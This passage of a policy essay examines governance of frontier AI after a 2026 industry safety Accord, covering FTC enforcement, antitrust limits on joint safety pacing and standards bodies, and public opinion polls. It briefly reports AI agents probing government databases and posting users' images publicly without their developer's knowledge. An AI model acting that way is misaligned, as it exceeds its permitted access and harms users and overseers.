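The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers even when no AI law applies, which gives a voluntary commitment some legal force. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a strong case. It would have a much weaker case against a company that called its controls "robust", because it would have to prove what the word meant and that the claim was false.

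The Accord's wording makes such a case harder. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, points out that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout. For a first offense, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks it. By then the model has been on the market for months or years.

Enforcement of this kind can also discourage clear promises. A company that commits to a precise safety test risks a lawsuit if it skips the test, and it can avoid that risk by promising nothing. The FTC's power therefore works best when something else, such as a statute or a demanding customer, requires companies to be specific.

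On September 30, the day after the Accord was signed, the FTC disclosed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, the investigation had begun weeks earlier, after a series of incidents, and concerned how the companies contain their AI agents and what they disclose about them. OpenAI's agents had probed government databases for months and had posted users' images on public sites without the company's knowledge. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

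The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which METR and the Accord's auditors cannot do. It also planned to demand testimony from METR, because METR had examined several of the incidents. The testimony could reveal whether METR's reviews were thorough, but demanding it could also make other nonprofits reluctant to take on such work, since few can afford a long federal investigation.

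FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attended the White House lunch where the executives signed the Accord, and has described their safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors through the cost of compliance. He may be right, but a regulator who doubts that the danger is real might not press companies to do more about it.

Private lawsuits are another way to hold companies to account. On the day of the signing, a legal nonprofit in California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, Nautilus reported. A court can order a company to disclose documents and pay for harm, but it too acts mostly after the harm is done.

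### Is the Accord's outside audit a real gain?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had written more generally in an earlier piece, *The empty national AI policy framework*, that "Power does not regulate itself." The Brookings Institution published both pieces and disclosed with the earlier one that Google, Amazon and Meta are among its donors.

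Wheeler accepts a role for companies in rule-making. When AI executives proposed a common system for setting standards to the G7 governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, as long as governments and civil society joined the process and someone could enforce the results. The Accord has neither that participation nor a means of enforcement. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, was blunter in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asking Congress to act.

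Defenders of the Accord begin with what companies were doing before it. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that other industries use outside audits because managers should not be the only people who decide whether their own controls work. Detailed rules for AI could soon be out of date, but an auditor can examine whatever safeguards a company is using at the time.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, goes further and counts it as an advantage that companies choose their own auditors, because this avoids the delays and costs of government licensing. An audit might find a flaw before anyone is hurt, and if something did go wrong, the audit record would help a court decide whether the company had been reckless or had made an honest mistake. Cato also expects the FTC to punish companies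 that break their commitments, although it concedes that the Accord may not be sustainable and leaves the government's role unclear.

Supporters of the Accord compare it with self-assessment, and an outside audit is a real improvement on that. Independent reviews were scarce before the Accord, which suggests that most signatories had not been getting them. Wheeler compares the Accord with rules that a public body can enforce, and it falls short of that standard. Evidence from the chemical industry supports Wheeler's view, since outside certification of Responsible Care had no detectable effect on pollution or accidents.

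If their contracts let auditors publish their findings and choose what to examine, the audits would meet part of Wheeler's objection even without a new law. President Trump has talked of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Such a committee could set common terms for the audits. But Trump said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the agreement.

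## May competitors lawfully make safety rules together?

American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors even when the companies mean well. A company that pauses training on its own has no antitrust problem, but the signatories of the Accord also promised to meet and set standards, and most of them compete with one another.

The main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. According to Holland & Knight, a law firm that examined pacing after Amodei's September essay, courts treat some agreements as illegal whatever the reasons for them, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's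 benefits to competition against its harm.

For example, if two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves, they break the law even if they only wanted to reduce waste. If they instead build a mill together, a court would ask whether the mill makes their bread cheaper or better and whether it helps them shut out other bakeries.

Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Customers who win can collect three times their losses.

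### Why safety did not excuse the engineers

Under the rule of reason, courts count lower prices and better products as benefits. AI companies need to know whether courts would also count public safety, and the leading case suggests they would not.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had forbidden its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work that could kill people. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had decided in favor of competition, and the Court thought exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believed competition was harming the public could ask Congress for an exemption.

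Advocates of joint pacing similarly argue that competition leads AI companies to build powerful models before they can make them safe. Even if a court accepted everything in Amodei's essay, it could still reject that argument as a defense.

Companies can better defend a shared safety rule if it improves the product. If customers can trust the safety tests, they may buy more AI services and compare them more easily, which benefits competition. This argument is stronger for a testing standard than for a slowdown, which gives customers less than they would otherwise get.

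### Sharing safety test results

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Exchanges like this are probably lawful. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents, as long as companies do not also exchange prices, costs or business plans.

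That separation is harder to maintain for unreleased models. A test showing that a rival's next model can break into computer networks is a safety warning, but it also reveals how capable the model is and perhaps how soon it will be ready.

According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members careful even about discussing how to detect Chinese distillation of their models, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. He also said that members had not discussed how to stop distillation.

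Official guidance is also missing. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in late 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include clear protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

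### Adopting a common testing standard

Courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason, and a federal statute confirms this approach for organizations that develop the standards. The danger is that companies may write a standard to exclude a rival.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how this can happen. Steel companies made most of the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, and a private association was about to approve a plastic alternative in its widely used safety code. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic pipe, which lost by four votes. The companies said burning plastic might give off toxic fumes, but the Supreme Court held that they could be liable because people with a financial interest had rigged a process that was supposed to be impartial.

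An AI safety test would raise similar suspicions if the largest developers wrote it and only they could afford to pass it. Holding open meetings, publishing the evidence and giving votes to people with no stake in the outcome would make the test easier to defend and improve its throughput legitimacy.

### Agreeing to slow down

A joint slowdown is the riskiest form of cooperation, because a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output. Holland & Knight notes that the form of cooperation matters a good deal. A court would view a promise to slow development collectively very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own schedule. OpenAI's November proposal for common limits on capability could have the same problem if developers adopted the limits by agreement, since they would be promising not to improve their products beyond a certain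 point.

Courts do not condemn every limit on output. Felstead notes that they may weigh an arrangement if they have little experience with its type, or if the product could not exist without it. Sports teams, for example, must agree on the rules of the game. AI developers could argue that pacing is new to the courts, but could hardly argue that AI cannot exist without pacing, because they already sell AI.

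Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a detailed scheme in 2023, three years before Amodei's essay. A failed safety test would trigger the pause:

1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
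4. The developer investigates the danger and adds safeguards, with outside help if needed.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold.

They described four versions, which Felstead later assessed under antitrust law.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little concern, because the companies have not agreed to anything |
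| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | Considerable risk that courts would condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Still risky, though independent and objective tests would help |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | No violation |

Alaga and Schuett favor the mutual auditor as a compromise between what would be good for society and what is likely to happen. They expect separate contracts with a third party to avoid the antitrust problem, though they note that they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, because one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Courts can also treat matching contracts with a middleman as an agreement among competitors. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against Apple for using separate contracts with book publishers to organize a price-fixing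 agreement among them.

Without a new law, voluntary pausing is the form of pausing that carries the least antitrust risk, but Alaga and Schuett ranked it last because nobody could enforce it. Anthropic's experience supports their view. In February 2026, the company gave up its promise to pause on its own, partly because its competitors might not stop. A binding promise from those competitors would have addressed that concern, but it would also be the kind most likely to break antitrust law.

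### Did the companies need a waiver?

Amodei acknowledged the problem in September and asked the government to mediate talks among developers "or at least enable" them. Officials would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

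They may have disagreed less than it seemed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI had already been talking to the other two companies for several weeks. The talks were apparently about working together on safety rather than slowing down. Amodei's plan included limits on the rate of progress, which carry much more legal risk.

Several current and former officials also doubted that companies needed an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, invited any frontier developer with a concern to a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the department's Antitrust Division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that companies have more room to cooperate than the waiver debate suggests.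 However, Mondaq points out that the 2014 statement on cybersecurity does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The officials' assurances are therefore most useful for the kinds of cooperation that already carried the least legal risk.

A waiver from the executive branch would also protect companies only partially. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. Only Congress can change the federal law that private plaintiffs rely on.

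Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to do this in July 2026, with two sponsors in the House. It would protect companies that share information about listed dangers, such as biological weapons, theft by hostile states and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. Companies could also coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model, but they would have to:

- notify the Justice Department before acting;
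- prove, if sued, that they acted in good faith and only to address a listed danger;
- set up controls to limit the use of any shared information for other purposes.

The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the danger worse. Just Security's article supports the bill, and its authors disclose that their institute advised the sponsors. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported an effort to pass a narrow exemption as part of the annual defense bill.

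Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One said industries had long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the engineers' case arguably prevents officials from trading competition for safety at all, and one thought the best policy was to regulate AI in advance. The Chamber, which represents businesses, did not name the experts or say how many replied, so the results are better evidence of the arguments than of how widely experts share them.

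If the engineers' case does rule out that trade, a joint slowdown would need an act of Congress, because guidance cannot make it lawful. Guidance would still help with shared testing.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in California. They want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok across the country. They argue that Amodei proposed a slowdown, that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, and that users will get less for their money.

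The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI company employees, which described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

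The agreement will be the hardest thing to prove. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that showing competitors behaved alike is not enough. The subscribers have somewhat more evidence, because rival executives publicly endorsed the same proposal within hours. But the executives' replies set no speed limit, date or penalty, and Musk said research was unlikely to slow. The subscribers will also have to show that they lost something, which may be difficult because Anthropic, for one, has kept releasing new models.

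OpenAI wrote that it had paused in September without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. That was a weakness for the public, because a pause by one company may achieve little, but it may help OpenAI in an antitrust case as evidence that the company decided alone.

### A cartel, or talks that need a supervisor?

The American Conservative article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would mainly benefit the companies proposing it. Frontier developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and several lose money. If all slowed down, they could cut that spending without fear of being overtaken. The article also compares Amodei's plan for verification to nineteenth-century railroads' support for published rates, which let members of a price-fixing cartel see who was secretly offering discounts.

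The argument about spending is strong. When Anthropic delays its own training, the cost is some evidence that the company means what it says. A joint delay would be weaker evidence, because it might save every participant money. The comparison with railroads is less convincing. Evaluators could report a company that broke a pacing agreement, but Anthropic's arrangement with METR has METR examine safety and excludes customer data.

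FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who said he was giving a personal opinion, was also suspicious, objecting that companies were asking for both an antitrust exemption and regulations that would keep competitors out (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, said a few companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

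Supporters of an exemption reply that competition creates a problem no company can solve alone. Suppose several developers would each give government testers 90 days with a new model instead of 30 if the others did the same. A developer that did this alone would reach the market two months later than the others, but an agreement among them might break the law. Just Security adds that researchers often need to warn a competitor quickly, while the official procedures for getting advice on a collaboration often take months.

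Talks under government supervision would answer part of each side's argument. An official in the room could stop a discussion of safety from turning to prices or launch dates, and a published record would let smaller developers and the public object. But the current administration has kept its rules for reviewing models private, and supervised talks run the same way would do little for smaller developers or the public.

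### An AI standards body modeled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then running Google's AI work, proposed a permanent, American-led standards body instead of occasional talks. It would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, 2026). Hassabis gave up his role running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026).

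His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, nonprofit organization that regulates American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Most brokers must belong to it, and their fees pay for it. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

The Trump administration was considering a similar body by mid-July, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On September 28, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal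 oversight but now planned to set up the body themselves.

A body that only published test results would face few legal obstacles. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testing changes companies' behavior only if they have to fix the problems it finds. To change their behavior, a standards body needs the power to require fixes, and that power creates legal problems whether or not Congress has authorized it.

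Without an act of Congress, antitrust law is an obstacle to competitors making safety rules together. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers had organized against competitors who copied their designs. They refused to sell to any shop that stocked the copies, sent inspectors into stores, held hearings and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled against them even assuming that copying designs was wrong. It called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that made its own rules for commerce and ran its own tribunals, and held that it had intruded on the power of Congress. Leading AI developers would be doing something similar if they persuaded cloud companies to refuse service to any developer that failed their test.

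If Congress gave the body its power, the legal problem would be constitutional. In 1933, Congress let industries draft "codes of fair competition" that became law when the president approved them. The American Conservative compares Amodei's proposals to this program. The Supreme Court struck the program down in *Schechter Poultry* (1935). The Court held that Congress could not let trade associations make whatever laws they thought good for their industries, and that Congress had given the president too few standards for approving the codes.

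A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court rejected a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. It thought this worse than giving the power to officials, because the rule-makers' interests might conflict with those of the competitors who had to obey them. A statute that let three leading developers set binding limits for every other developer would face the same objection.

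The Accord avoids this problem because it has no legal force and binds nobody who did not sign. New York's law mostly avoids it too, since a developer's safety framework binds only that developer.

FINRA has survived because a public agency can overrule it, but a recent case suggests that the timing of the agency's review matters. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, through an accelerated procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. An expelled broker might be out of business before the SEC looked at the case, so the court thought Alpine was likely to win its argument that FINRA was exercising government power without enough supervision. The ruling was preliminary, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. That same month it upheld a telephone subsidy program run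 with the help of a private company, because a federal agency still made the final decisions.

In an emergency, a private AI standards body would be most useful if it could stop a dangerous model at once, but under the reasoning in Alpine's case, a public agency might have to review the order before it took effect. Congress could solve this by having the private body test models and recommend action, while an agency issued the order.

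The United States would first need a federal agency with the authority over frontier AI that the SEC has over brokers. No such agency exists, so an AI standards body created now would have industry members, as FINRA does, but no public supervisor like the SEC. Hassabis seems to accept that the industry cannot settle everything itself. On December 4, at the launch of voluntary AI principles in London, he said that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone".

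### What does legality show about legitimacy?

A joint slowdown could be illegal and still be the right thing to do. The engineers may have been right that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, and AI developers may be right that racing is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the engineers' defense because they had made a decision that belonged to Congress. It did not decide whether their restraint would have saved lives.

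Under antitrust law, each developer may decide how dangerous a model can be before the company stops, provided that it decides alone. That independence protects competition, but it does not give the company public authority to choose a level of risk for everyone else.

Antitrust law also lets only some of the people affected bring a case. Subscribers can sue on the grounds that a slowdown might make a service they pay for less valuable, but someone who has never used a chatbot, and could die in an attack that one made possible, cannot bring an antitrust case against companies for competing too recklessly. A court could therefore find an agreement lawful without considering the people who could be harmed most.

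## Does the public accept safety rules made by AI companies?

Polls in 2026 found that most Americans wanted slower and more careful AI development, which companies promised in many of their safety measures, but most also distrusted the people making those promises.

Reports on these polls often conflate worry about AI, support for slower development, support for legislation, and trust in companies to regulate themselves. A person can have one of these attitudes without the others. For example, someone may worry about AI but still want the United States to build it quickly because they worry more about China getting ahead.

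### Worry and the wish to slow down

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day after the Accord, reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% thought there was a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The results are compatible, since people can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

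Americans' views on the speed of AI development were much the same before and after the attack on Hugging Face. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% said "too fast" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The two polls asked different questions, so a small change in opinion could have gone undetected. But most Americans evidently thought AI was advancing too quickly months before AI executives called for a slowdown.

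How much people say they want to slow AI development depends on the choices pollsters offer. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction. That figure may include people who mainly object to a data center near their home.

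Voters' support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans on advanced AI, asked likely voters about such a ban in a June survey. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21% (AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026)).

Measures such as Anthropic's training delay fit what most Americans want. Shortly before the Accord, 55% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% that it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But people who support a delay may not agree that Anthropic should decide how long it lasts.

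### The wish for law and trust in companies

| What the pollsters asked | Poll | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | Quinnipiac, adults, published September 30, 2026 | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Should companies have to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, or choose whether to? | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11, 2026 | 65% required, 22% voluntary | AI Policy Institute |
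| Should the government set safety standards and check compliance, or should companies do both themselves? | Same poll | 62% government, 24% companies | AI Policy Institute |
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | Quinnipiac, as above | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults, four days ending September 20, 2026 | 73% worry that they have not | The Straits Times |
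| How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? | Pew, 5,119 adults, February 17–23, 2026 | 59% have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |
| How confident are you that the US government will regulate AI effectively? | Same poll | 67% have little or no confidence | Gottfried and colleagues |

Public support for legislation is broad but varies with the wording of the question. In the Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favored immediate federal regulation, while 86% told Quinnipiac they would require independent standards. The words "immediate" and "federal" may each put some people off. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. That question combines two claims and includes no argument against either, so the result probably overstates support.

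Support for required review differs little by party. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferred it. The widest division in the survey was by age, with only 50% of voters under 35 preferring required review.

Trust in companies is low on every measure, but Americans surveyed by Pew were even more skeptical of the government's ability to regulate AI than of companies' ability to develop it responsibly. Partisanship explains part of the skepticism of government, as many people seem to be judging whoever is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government on AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%.

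In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 61% of 1,001 registered voters wanted some part of government to oversee AI (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president). The tech industry was the most popular single choice, at 28%, because support for government oversight was split among three options.

In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent. Yet 54% assigned a great deal of responsibility to the tech industry, slightly more than the 51% who said the same of the federal government. These answers are consistent if people mean that companies must make their products safe, just as a carmaker is responsible for its brakes even though the government sets the standard.

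None of these questions closely describes the Accord. Under the AI Policy Institute's company-led option, companies judge their own compliance, whereas the Accord adds an outside auditor or evaluator. Some of the 62% who chose government standards might accept the Accord's arrangement, so the survey is better evidence of opposition to pure self-assessment than to the Accord.

### Opinion outside the United States

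American polls also leave out most of the people at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which compiles surveys from more than 30 countries, finds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments to regulate AI the most, and that trust is lower in North America and Europe. People in Singapore might therefore see a company's rule as a useful addition to law, while people in Chicago might see the same rule as a poor substitute for it.

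Australians look mainly to their government to manage AI's risks, but few know what it is doing. The *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026), which the philanthropic foundation Minderoo published as part of a campaign for AI rules, found that only 9% of respondents had heard of the national AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. After reading a short description, most thought these initiatives could be effective, but this was a first impression. Opinions of company safety frameworks are probably no firmer.

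### What would raise acceptance?

Americans respond especially well to independent checks. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed in June 2026 supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted to require companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. The question about test results mentioned no cost or delay, so agreeing was easy. Even so, the result suggests a simple improvement to the Accord, whose signatories could promise to publish their auditors' findings.

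People may also prefer scientists to companies or politicians. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults who should determine the development of very advanced AI, the top three choices were international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations, followed by AI companies. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the ranking fits the strong support for independent standards in other polls.

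Rules can also make people accept something they would otherwise reject. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them without any AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. When the data centers came with safety, security and transparency requirements and help for displaced workers, support for the ban fell to 38%, and the share willing to allow a data center rose from 21% to 47%. Because the second offer contained several benefits, it is unclear how much of the change was due to the safety rules.

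Experiments on political decisions suggest that a fairer process increases acceptance only modestly. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) varied both how a decision was made and whether participants liked the result, using hypothetical cases and real decisions. They found that getting the preferred outcome affected acceptance far more than fair procedures did.

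These experiments concerned public authorities rather than AI companies. The way a decision is made may matter more for companies, because people have less reason to trust them. If the finding also applies to companies, a company will easily win acceptance for delaying a model, since most people want a slower pace, but outside review will do less to win acceptance for releasing a model that people fear.

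### When companies consult the public

In 2023 Anthropic let members of the public draft a constitution, the list of principles used to train its chatbot. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants cast 38,252 votes on proposed rules and contributed 1,127 statements of their own.

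Anthropic turned the statements with wide public support into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of its ideas matched those in the company's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. The model was less biased in tests than one trained on the company's constitution, and about as good at language and mathematics.

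Members of the public produced workable rules that did not make the model less capable. But Anthropic had chosen the subject, screened the participants and decided how to turn their statements into principles. It had no obligation to use the result in a commercial product, though it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

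Other companies kept the final decision too. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave, but said in advance that the experiments would not be binding. Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. These projects dealt with how a chatbot should treat its users. The companies did not ask the public which dangerous capability should stop a release, or how large a risk of mass death would be acceptable, although those decisions affect the public most.

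Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* uses the term "participation-washing" for consultation that leaves control with the organization, which collects criticism, turns it into a harmless report and carries on as before. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that people need to be able to contest a company's decisions, a demand similar to Pettit's. The charge of participation-washing doesn't quite fit OpenAI, which was open about the limits of its experiments, but that openness gave participants no more power.

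Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* defends company-run consultation, arguing that the heads of AI companies may be better placed than any government to organize a worldwide discussion because they already reach people in most countries. The article concedes that the result would have "limited legitimacy", but points out that men wrote the first democratic constitutions while women had no say, and that later generations corrected this.

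The comparison leaves out that excluded people won votes, seats in legislatures and access to courts, and used them to correct the rules. People left out of an AI company's consultation gain no similar power over the next one unless the company or the law provides it.

Public bodies can run their own consultations. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists several, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, the Common Ground Panels in Utah and Engaged California. A legislature could ask such a panel to advise on danger thresholds and then enact the advice, as the Cambridge city council did with its residents' recommendations on DNA research.

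### Is the public absent from the decisions?

Austin argues that a handful of executives and officials are deciding in private meetings how to govern a dangerous technology, and that both groups have strong incentives to accelerate its development. As one example, Austin cites Altman's remark that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it, a choice nobody elected Altman to make for others. Austin concludes that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

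Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies that tried to slow down. The Accord then seemed to allow the same companies to meet and agree on safety standards. Austin thinks this works like an informal antitrust waiver that the administration can withdraw whenever it dislikes what the companies agree on. The FTC is investigating several signatories, and its chairman also joined the federal task force that manages relations with them. If Austin is right, the companies were under pressure, and the Accord may not have been fully voluntary.

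Elected officials did take part in the Accord. Trump signed it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting, according to Common Dreams (2026). In a representative democracy, officials may make agreements without holding a vote on each one, and voters can punish them later. The election five weeks after the signing gave Democrats control of the next Congress, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash.

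This answers the charge that no one with a public mandate was present, but it does not show that the public authorized the Accord. Johnson attended, but Congress never voted on the text, and Representative Yvette Clarke complained of "another closed-door meeting". An election weeks or months later also gives voters only an imprecise way to judge the Accord, because they have to weigh AI policy together with prices, wars and everything else. No elected official took part in OpenAI's decision that GPT-6.2 Astra was safe enough to release.

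Austin's use of the polls is more questionable. The polls show that most people want binding standards, but CBS News found that most Americans also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Few pollsters have asked how long a delay people would accept if it meant losing that lead. Austin can fairly conclude that officials are ignoring the public's wish for rules, but the polls don't show what those rules should be.

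### Popular rules and legitimate rules

Even a popular company rule could lack normative legitimacy. People may believe a company has the right to decide because they have heard little about the rule or the company has misled them. A majority can also approve a risk that falls mainly on other people. If 80% of Americans were happy with a company's danger threshold, their approval would not amount to consent from the other 20%, or from anyone in Nigeria or Brazil.

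An unpopular decision can still be legitimate. A judge who frees a hated defendant for lack of evidence may anger nearly everyone and still be entitled to do it. The judge's authority comes from a law that the public can change, and a higher court can hear an appeal.

An AI company that sets an unpopular danger threshold does not have a court's authority to fall back on. It can appeal to its expertise and results, but three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people making that appeal, and outsiders can seldom check the results. Distrust therefore weakens a company's claim to decide more than it weakens a court's.

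## Do voluntary commitments delay legislation or prepare it?

Most Americans want binding safety standards for AI, and company pledges may affect whether they get them. A pledge can persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, or it can give them a practice that companies have already tried. Voluntary measures forestall legislation when they make it less likely or weaker. (Federal preemption is a different matter, in which a federal law overrides state laws.)

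### Why companies volunteer

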